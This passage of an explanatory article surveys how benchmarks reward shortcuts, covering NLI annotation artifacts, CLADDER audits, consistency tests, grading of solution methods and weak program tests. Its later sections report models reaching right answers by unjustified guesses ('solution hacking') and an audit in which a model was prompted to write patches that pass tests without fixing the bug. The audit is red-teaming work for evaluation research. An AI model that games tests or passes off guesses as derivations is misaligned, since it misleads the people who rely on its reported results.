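where the two values of s are the accuracies on shortened and full questions, and c is chance accuracy. With three equally common answers, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65%.

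### Sentence pairs written by crowd workers

The method became well known in 2018 through natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

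In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test right, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it got about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

The classifier had learned the workers' writing habits. Many workers wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "not" or "nobody", and a neutral sentence by inventing a purpose for what someone was doing. For entailments they often chose vaguer words, such as "animal" for a dog. The word "cat" pointed to contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words that pointed most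 strongly to entailment.

Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. They can exist even when every pair has the right label, so checking pairs one at a time would not reveal them.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested models given only the hypothesis, without the premise, on ten datasets. On six, the models beat always guessing the most common label. On one of them, the model scored 86.6%, when the best published result with both sentences was 80.6%. They also pointed out that a model without the premise may be drawing on statistical irregularities in the data or on knowledge of the world, and that the latter could be a legitimate part of understanding language.

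Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the easy questions may also be easier for other reasons, and 72.7% is still about twice the accuracy of guessing.

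### What a high or a low baseline proves

If a system scores high with part of each question removed, a similar score on the full questions isn't evidence that a model learned the intended rule. However, the high baseline doesn't prove that a model given the full questions ignores that part.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise. They took SNLI pairs that a simple model could get right from artifacts and rewrote each premise so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted a premise set in a green field. Changing the setting of the premise to the Sahara made the hypothesis true. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would get every rewritten pair wrong.

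RoBERTa, a language model trained on the ordinary SNLI pairs, got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten pairs right for five of the six possible label changes. It got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so in those cases it often still answered from the hypothesis. Overall, the model clearly used the premise, even though it could have done well on its training data without it.

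A low score from a partial-input baseline means that one kind of model found no usable pattern in one part of the input. The full input can still contain a shortcut. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each sentence of a pair. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, but the two together determined the label. Every partial-input baseline had to fail because neither sentence alone helped predict the label. A model that saw both sentences could score 100% by using the code words and ignoring everything else.

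They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the questions that had seemed hard because the first model got them wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The likely label is contradiction, since children in photographs tend to smile at cameras.

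*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents HANS, a stress test for a more important pattern of this kind. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. By that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor". They found 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. One narrower version of the rule applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and another applies when it is a complete phrase or clause of the premise.

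HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, answered "entailment" almost every time. Where the rules were wrong, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) measured BERT's accuracy at 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer.

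A hypothesis-only baseline could not have revealed this shortcut, because overlap depends on both sentences. The shortcut also matters for interpreting Srikanth and Rudinger's result, because a model that checks for overlap is using the premise, but not in the way the test's makers intended.

Low scores are even harder to interpret when testers don't retrain the model on the partial input. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took three models trained on full MNLI pairs and tested them without the premise. They scored 35% to 36%, the same as always giving the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that the models don't exploit artifacts. But a model that has never seen an input without a premise may give the same answer every time, even if it exploits artifacts in full pairs.

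### Newer models on the same data

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis returned to MNLI in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, testing eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted whole classes of words from both sentences in each example, and did the same with ANLI, whose examples were written to fool strong models. With all nouns deleted, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but was tested on a smaller sample.

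Damaged questions make models fall back on one answer. When the nouns were removed from MNLI questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Its plain accuracy suggests that it kept 22% of its above-chance performance, but correcting for its preference for that answer raises the figure to 49%.

With the premise deleted, the six models with corrected scores kept 17% to 39% on MNLI and 15% to 37% on ANLI, and three of them kept more on ANLI than on MNLI. The ANLI writers don't seem to have removed the cues in the hypotheses, even though the questions are much harder to answer without nouns.

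Models could also do well on damaged MNLI questions because they remember the originals. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for the premises in the public training data of the OLMo models. Answers to the questions whose premises they found there were no more robust to the damage than answers to the rest. They also built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Human volunteers checked the labels.

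With nouns deleted, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the cue-free pairs. The order reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not". The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the cue-free pairs. Reliance on small words in the hypothesis can explain this reversal, but memorization can't, since the pairs were new. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern because most pairs had only one human rater and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

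When the cue-free pairs were intact, the models got 93% to 98% of them right, so they can evidently make these inferences without an easy cue. MNLI scores can't show how often they do, because a correct answer earns the same credit whether the model made the inference or used a cue.

### CLADDER and its freshly generated questions

Old benchmarks are easy to criticize because their questions have been on the internet for years. CLADDER, released in 2023, was meant to avoid that problem by generating new questions about cause and effect on demand. The program picks a causal graph (a diagram of which things influence which), a type of question and some probabilities, then turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question and calculates the answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which describes the design, warns that models may answer causal questions by repeating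 verbal patterns from their training data.

Fresh questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but they still share the generator's regularities, as Zhang and colleagues found with their logic problems. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. They gave it surface features such as the question's length, the presence of certain phrases, the first, second and last probabilities, and how these compared in size, but not the causal graph. It correctly answered 86.8% of the questions held out from training, compared with about 50% for guessing.

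An earlier audit of simple text features, cited by Clarke and colleagues, had ranked CLADDER among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. So a low baseline can simply mean that nobody has tried the right features yet. The table compares the forest with two OpenAI models on some of the ten question types, in percent.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
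|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 94.5 |
| Whether to adjust for other causes (74 questions) | 62.2 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 48.6 | 72.2 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 84.4 | 93.5 | 94.7 |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's superficial patterns from copies of its data. The evidence that CLADDER contains such patterns is much better than the evidence that the models learned them this way.

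Many questions about the average effect of a treatment give the chance of some outcome without the treatment and with it, then ask whether the treatment would increase that chance. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease gives nearly all the right answers. This works even for questions that list as many as seven probabilities.

But comparing two probabilities is the correct calculation when nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome. It can fail when something does. Suppose that a treatment raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones, and that doctors give it mostly to severe cases. If 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients are severe cases, the overall recovery rates are

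$$0.8(40\%) + 0.2(90\%) = 50\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2(30\%) + 0.8(80\%) = 70\%.$$

A treatment can help everyone even though treated patients do worse than untreated ones. A solver has to check the causal graph to know whether this could be happening. Comparing the two groups' outcomes is therefore a shortcut only if the solver would also do it when the causal graph makes the comparison invalid. CLADDER contains too few cases where the comparison gives the wrong answer to distinguish solvers that check the graph from solvers that always compare.

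The collider questions have a simpler flaw. A collider is a common effect of two causes. Among cases where the effect is present, the causes may be correlated although neither influences the other. In CLADDER, these questions are about whether one cause affects the other. The correct answer is always no, or always yes when the question is phrased as whether one does *not* affect the other. The wording alone determines the answer, and the forest scored 100%.

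Every language model except GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 73.1% or less on this task, which should have been easy if the models had absorbed the generator's patterns. The forest did no better than random guessing on counterfactuals without chance. With reasoning, both language models scored over 93% on those, so they weren't using the forest's features there.

### What happens when the causal information is gone

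Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions. Without these, formal causal reasoning can't in general reach a unique answer, but five frontier models' overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence that a high CLADDER score doesn't require the graph. It is weaker evidence that models ignore the graph when they have it, both for the reason Srikanth and Rudinger gave and because a model can guess much of a graph from a familiar story.

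Next, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above 50%. They argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning should have dropped to 50%, since the answer can't be calculated from what is left. But a good guess can beat 50% without any knowledge of the generator. If two probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who sees only one can guess which is larger by checking whether it is above one half, and will be right 75% of the time. When all the numbers are gone, common sense about the story may still help, and the collider questions can be answered without numbers anyway. The models' accuracy should therefore be compared with that of the best guess from the remaining text, which will be higher than 50%.

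Deleting single words gives more direct evidence about a model. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never did after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question on a different subject correctly 8% of the time, and deleting any of several words raised this to almost 100%. A correct method should not depend on these words. These examples show that the model's method is unstable, but not that the method came from CLADDER.

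The evidence that models were trained on CLADDER data is indirect. The data have been public since 2023, other researchers have copied them widely, and later models score higher than earlier ones. But later models are also better at reasoning in general, which could also explain their higher scores. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that one OpenAI model, o4-mini, produced text in CLADDER's style unprompted, which suggests that it had seen the data.

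Four open models scored 52% to 64% before training on CLADDER questions. All four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. But examples with correct answers could have taught the models either the right method or a shortcut, and the improvement doesn't show which.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark similar to CLADDER, has 1,200 questions with made-up names, such as whether Y would still occur without X if X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y. Exactly half of the answers are "yes", so guessing would score about 50%. The commercial models scored 48.6% to 52.2%, even those that scored over 90% on CLADDER.

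In Chen and colleagues' tests, several models scored 50% by giving the same answer to every question of a type. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with an ordinary prompt but 75.8% with one that led it through the causal steps. A score near 50% can therefore result from the prompt or from how a model reads the question, so it doesn't prove that the model can't do the reasoning. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, but they let two models reason first. Those models still scored 50.3% and 52.1%, which is harder to attribute to these causes.

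The forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which Clarke and colleagues describe as transfer from CLADDER. That is surprising, because the forest scored at chance on the CLADDER questions most like those in CounterBench. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns as the forest, they should have done better on CounterBench than they did. Clarke and colleagues accept that the commercial models aren't relying on the same transferable features.

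The audit undermines CLADDER as evidence of causal reasoning, but it doesn't show how the models get their answers. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and its data private, or at least reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public data. Reporting that score is easy, and here it would have shown readers that scoring 85% is little evidence of causal reasoning.

### Choices without a question, and questions without an image

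In another version of the baseline, used for multiple-choice tests, a model sees the answer options but not the question. Some researchers have called benchmarks flawed because models score highly under this condition. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, argue that whether a benchmark is flawed depends on how the model succeeds.

In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, because the other items are hard to dispose of, and choose the can for that reason. That inference takes real knowledge, and the model is in effect answering the original question.

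Balepur and colleagues tested whether models were using shortcuts or inferring the missing question. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options, and asked each model to choose an answer and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only if the models' majority vote was correct and the guessed question didn't match the real one. GPT-5 also judged whether the questions matched, and agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

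They applied this to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the models chose the right answer 83% of the time without seeing the question, but only 6% of the questions counted as having shortcuts. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social situations, 23% did. Choices-only accuracy can therefore greatly exaggerate how common shortcuts are.

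Crediting a model with inferring the missing question may go too far, because a model that has seen the question before could recognise its options and recall the rest. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a correctly guessed question is as much a sign of memory as of inference. A model might also choose an answer from a superficial cue and work out the question afterwards.

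Shortcuts in the options seemed to make little difference to ordinary scores. When ten models saw the full question, they got 73% of the flagged questions and 77% of the others right, on average across the benchmarks. Leaving out the flagged questions didn't change the models' ranking. The models may still use such cues, since the flagged questions could be harder in other ways.

Tests with pictures have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues list earlier studies that found artifacts in this way in questions about photographs, conversations about pictures and navigation tasks. Gururangan and colleagues mention a related task, finding the object that a phrase describes, on which models did well without the phrase. A model may also answer a question about a photograph from knowledge, for example by saying that a banana is yellow without seeing it. To find out whether the model uses the picture,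 a tester could include a photograph of a green banana, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with text when they rewrote premises so that the usual guess would be wrong.

The clearest case of models answering from what they already know is BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages from the research literature. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five models 1,519 of its yes-or-no questions without the passages and measured how well each model ranked questions whose answer is "yes" above those whose answer is "no". The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. A simple classifier trained on the questions' wording did no better on recent questions than always giving the most common answer, and there was no sign that the models had memorised the test.

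The models probably knew the biology, which would make the high baseline good news for someone who wants a model with medical knowledge. But BioASQ is a poor test of whether a model bases its answers on the documents it is given, because a model can score well without reading them.

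## Testing frontier models with repeated, altered and method-graded questions

Removing part of a question shows whether it can be answered without that part, but not how a model handles the complete question. Testers can learn more by repeating a question, or altering it without changing the method it requires, and giving credit only if every answer is right. They can also read a model's working and grade how it reached the answer.

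### Requiring every answer to be right

Suppose that a model answers each of five variants of a question correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right with probability

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

As with the tokens of an answer, the true figure depends on how the mistakes are distributed. It is 90% if they are all on the same tenth of the questions, and 50% if no question has more than one. In practice mistakes tend to cluster, because some questions are harder for a model than others.

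An agent's successes can cluster heavily on a few tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of an agent using Anthropic's model Sonnet on each of 87 tasks. The agent succeeded in 19.3% of runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the agent would succeed all five times on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8%. It succeeded sometimes on another 12 and never on the other 63. One run per task would not be enough to distinguish the tasks the agent solves every time from those it solved by luck.

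Many benchmarks give a model credit if any of several tries succeeds. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scores 96.5% on 17 programming tasks when one success in three tries is enough, and 77.1% when all three must succeed.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, an early test of language models with altered questions. They turned school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers, which can change the answer but not the method. Accuracy fell even when they changed only the numbers. The models may have memorised the original problems, or the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder. The models of 2024 are long out of date, so GSM-Symbolic now matters mainly for its design.

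In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) combined altered questions with repeated tries. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each made up of four questions with the same underlying logic but different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model answers each question four times and earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

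The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. If its mistakes were independent, its family score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶), so they must be concentrated in a few families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on families, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

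These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so many of them would probably fail some families too.

### Changes that should make no difference

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered existing benchmark questions without changing their answers. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant phrases, or had a language model paraphrase the question. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the altered question still contained everything needed to answer it.

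Romanou and colleagues measured how much the most harmful edit in each group lowered scores, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Changes to words, such as typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models have replaced both. Among six open models, a single type of edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases, so a small lead on one version of a benchmark may not mean much.

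They also measured how much of the variation in a model's results came from the edits. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{E}[q(1-q)].$$

Var(q) measures how much difficulty varies between questions. The average of q(1 − q) measures how often the model is right on some versions of a question and wrong on others. If a model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, it scores 50% and all its variance is in Var(q). It would also score 50% if it got half the versions of every question right, but then all its variance would be in the average of q(1 − q).

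That other term made up about half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. A model that samples its answers at random might have answered the same question differently on another run, so these shares are upper limits on the effect of the edits.

### Unreliable, or using a shortcut?

A model that fails some versions of a question may be using the right method and making occasional slips, or it may be using a shortcut that works only on the other versions. Repeating each version helps to tell these apart. Suppose that a model gives four wrong answers among the 16 for a family in Humanity's First Exam. If the errors fell at random, the chance that all four would be on the same question is

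$$\frac{4}{\binom{16}{4}} = \frac{4}{1820} \approx 0.2\%.$$

A model that always fails one question and never fails the other three therefore probably has a systematic problem with that question, though not necessarily a shortcut. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception, so the model may be unable to make out one of the pictures. Wrong answers are better evidence of a shortcut if they match the answers the shortcut would produce, as they did when Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in arithmetic problems.

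A model can succeed consistently by using a shortcut, and only variants that break the shortcut can expose it. Charton's base-10 network, for example, would nearly always get credit for a family of four number pairs that each have a GCD of 5, but almost never for a family with a GCD of 3.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such variants from a question that spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may be taking this into account, or it may default to driving for any question of this kind. To find out which, a tester can ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, in which case walking is the better choice.

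Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each pair, an unstated constraint makes the more cautious action necessary, and in the other a small edit removes the constraint. Human raters confirmed that the edit reversed the best answer. The researchers asked ten models each question seven times and calculated selectivity, which is the rate of cautious choices when the constraint applies minus the rate when it doesn't. A model that always chooses the cautious action has a selectivity of 0.

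| Model | Cautious choice, constraint applies | Cautious choice, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on questions where the constraint applied, but came fourth in selectivity. In 19 of the 100 pairs, its most common answer was the cautious one in both versions. Random errors can't explain this, because they would also have produced pairs in which the model ignored a real constraint, and there were none. The model would have looked perfect if it had been asked only the constrained questions, however many times. The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues used the same raters' answers to decide which pairs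 to keep.

They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. The distance should not matter, since the car has to be there. Yet every model's preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, although the distance still affected the strength of its preference. It only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so the need to bring the car was enough to make it recommend driving.

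### Grading how a model reached the answer

Instead of inferring the method from a pattern of answers, testers can read the written solution. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for what they call solution hacking. A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces the skill that the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that experts would not accept. They ask three questions to decide:

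1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the targeted skill, or exercise that skill in a different way?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

A solution can differ from the official one without being a hack. Trying out candidates is also allowed if that is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive.

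Ren and colleagues collected 11 models' solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a panel of up to three language models judge the methods. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge.

These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a hack requires a right answer. Among right answers to the harder problems, the panel flagged between 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 got 42.0% of these problems right, or 33.1% without the flagged solutions. The mix of models explains part of the rise with difficulty, because weak models attempted only the harder problems. For the strongest version in each model family, the rates rose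 with difficulty from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

To check the judges, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by three models, one expert to each solution. The experts called 35.2% of them hacks. This is not a natural rate, because the researchers had stratified the pool to include more hacks. An earlier automatic judge had flagged 107 of the 300 solutions, and they had deliberately taken more of those than a random sample would contain. They later corrected for this with

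$$\text{hack rate} = a f + b(1-f),$$

where f is the share of all solutions that the earlier judge flags, a is the share of flagged solutions that experts call hacks, and b is the share of unflagged solutions that experts call hacks. In physics, f was about 13%, a was 53.6% and b was 16.7%, which gives a rate of about 22%.

The final panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 65%. The panel found 61% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their reported rates are lower bounds, which is too strong. If h is the true rate and these error rates hold, the panel flags a share of

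$$0.61h + 0.17(1-h),$$

which is more than h whenever h is below about 30%. The error rates clearly vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to common problems. The correction for stratified sampling does suggest that the earlier judge missed more hacks than it invented, at least for the three models whose work the experts read. But it doesn't guarantee this for every model and subject, so the smaller rates in particular could be too high.

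### When a search is a proof

The main example of a hack in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* uses a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and looked for primes among the nearby odd numbers. It then multiplied sets of consecutive primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues object that the model replaced the intended derivation with a search and checked only that its answer had the right product.

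For this problem, matching the product is enough to prove the answer. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization, apart from the order of the factors, so once the model has six consecutive primes with the right product, no other six can work.

Searching near the sixth root is also sound. The product would be too small if all six primes were below the root and too large if all were above it, so the root must lie between the smallest and the largest. That leaves only five possible sets of consecutive primes. The same method can be used to write 1,001 as a product of three consecutive primes. Its cube root is just over 10, so the primes must be 5, 7 and 11 or 7, 11 and 13. The first set multiplies to 385 and the second to 1,001, so the second is the answer.

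This solution should not count as a hack by the third of Ren and colleagues' own questions. They may still be right that the model didn't use the skill the problem was meant to test. The search would be useless for a product of six large primes that are far apart. But the problem specified consecutive primes, and a solver is entitled to use that information. If the test makers wanted to measure another skill, they needed a problem that this method can't solve.

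Some of their other examples are much better evidence of a bad method. One problem asks for the greatest possible length of a tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. A model wrote that a certain formula was "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it for 1,038. Adding any multiple of

$$(n-4)(n-6)(n-8)$$

to the formula gives another one that passes the same three checks, because this product is zero for 4, 6 and 8 points. For 1,038 points it is over a billion, so the checks rule out almost nothing about the answer. The model needed an argument that no longer tour exists.

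In a chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and found that it fitted. The answer was right, but the model never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its solution didn't rule them out.

Ren and colleagues also tried telling three models not to use such shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on the harder problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were right and not flagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues infer that the models mostly could not have derived the correct answers they no longer gave. This is plausible for guesses, but the strictest instructions also told the models to withhold an answer if any key step was a search, so a model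 that had found the six primes would have had to decline.

Milder instructions allowed a search if it was the intended method and the model explained why the search was complete. With these instructions, accuracy fell only to 39.8%, and 35.1% of solutions were correct and not flagged. The strictest instructions seem to have prevented some good solutions as well as the guesses.

### Grading whole proofs

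In proof grading, a solution earns full marks only if its argument establishes the answer. The formula for the longest tour would lose marks because the model never proved it. The search for six primes could get full marks if the solution showed that each number was prime and explained why the factorization is unique. Proof grading therefore catches answers that a model reached by luck or from memory but didn't justify. A valid proof is correct however the model found it, but it doesn't show whether the model used a particular skill.

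Checking every step can be difficult. In one solution that Ren and colleagues describe, a model wrote that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime, but the number was 23² × 1,867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, while an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. An automatic step checker also serves a different purpose from a judge of methods. When Ren and colleagues tried one, it found errors in 53.0% of the correct solutions that used a legitimate method and passed 14.7% of the hacks.

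In 2025, expert graders still found broken logic and unjustified assumptions in contest proofs by models that were good at getting final answers. That same year, an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs. Frontier models have since contributed to computer-checked proofs of famous open problems, including OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and Alpöge's with Claude on the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

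OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The benchmark's makers chose answers that are hard to guess, but it grades final answers, so this score doesn't measure how many of the model's arguments were valid. The famous proofs don't measure this either, because they are successes that people selected for attention.

Ren and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to guess. If a training program rewards any solution with the right final answer, guessing and checking always brings more reward than giving up, and a lucky guess gets as much reward as a proof. They have not tested this conjecture by training models with different rewards.

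## Program tests as scores and as training rewards

Most coding benchmarks evaluate a program by running it on a set of test inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Developers also use such tests to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a problem, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted solutions more likely. When the verifier is a set of tests, some wrong programs can pass. These false positives inflate benchmark scores, and in training they earn the same reward as correct programs.

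### How often wrong programs pass

A program that fails on 20% of inputs passes three independent random tests with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. It takes 14 such tests to bring this probability below 5%. Real tests are rarely independent because many check similar cases, so even a large number of tests can miss a fault.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early system for programming contests and its problem collection, CodeContests. The collection's estimated false positive rate was 62% at first. The developers cut it to 4% by altering existing inputs to make more tests and by filtering the collection. A year later, the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, 80 times as many tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the added tests lowered models' scores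 by as much as 28.9% and that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions had errors.

Even after the improvements to CodeContests, its tests accepted many programs that gave the right output too slowly. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that such programs made up 46% of those that passed. For APPS, another collection of programming problems, it reports that 60% of the programs that passed were wrong.

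One of their examples shows why random tests miss slow programs. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately, while a good one calculates each node's distance using its parent's. In a tree of 100,000 nodes, each attached to a randomly chosen earlier node, the average node is about 11 steps from the root, so the naive program takes about 1.1 million steps and finishes quickly. If the nodes form a single chain, the naive program takes 5 billion steps. Random trees of this size are practically never chains, so a tester has to build one deliberately.

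He and colleagues therefore had a language model write programs that generate several kinds of test. Some of these programs produce random inputs. When a problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, others produce inputs for each answer separately, so the test set is stratified by answer. For the hardest tests, the model first describes flawed solutions, then writes a program to generate inputs that make those solutions fail. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions. On average, the share of accepted programs that were correct was about 11 percentage points higher with these tests than with existing ones.

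### Audits of software-repair benchmarks

In newer benchmarks, models have to repair real software. Each task in SWE-bench Verified consists of a project's code and a problem report. The tests include some that the original code fails and the developers' fix passes.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Gupta and Joshi had the model Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that pass the tests for 49 of these tasks without solving the reported problem. The model saw the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix. They report that it succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, and that an attacker that could keep trying succeeded on 28.5%. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the figure was at least 25%. These are shares of tasks with a gap in their tests. The share of accepted patches that are wrong could be lower, because a programmer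 trying to solve the problem might never exploit these gaps. A failed attack doesn't prove that a task's tests are sound, and the 49 tasks came from only two projects.

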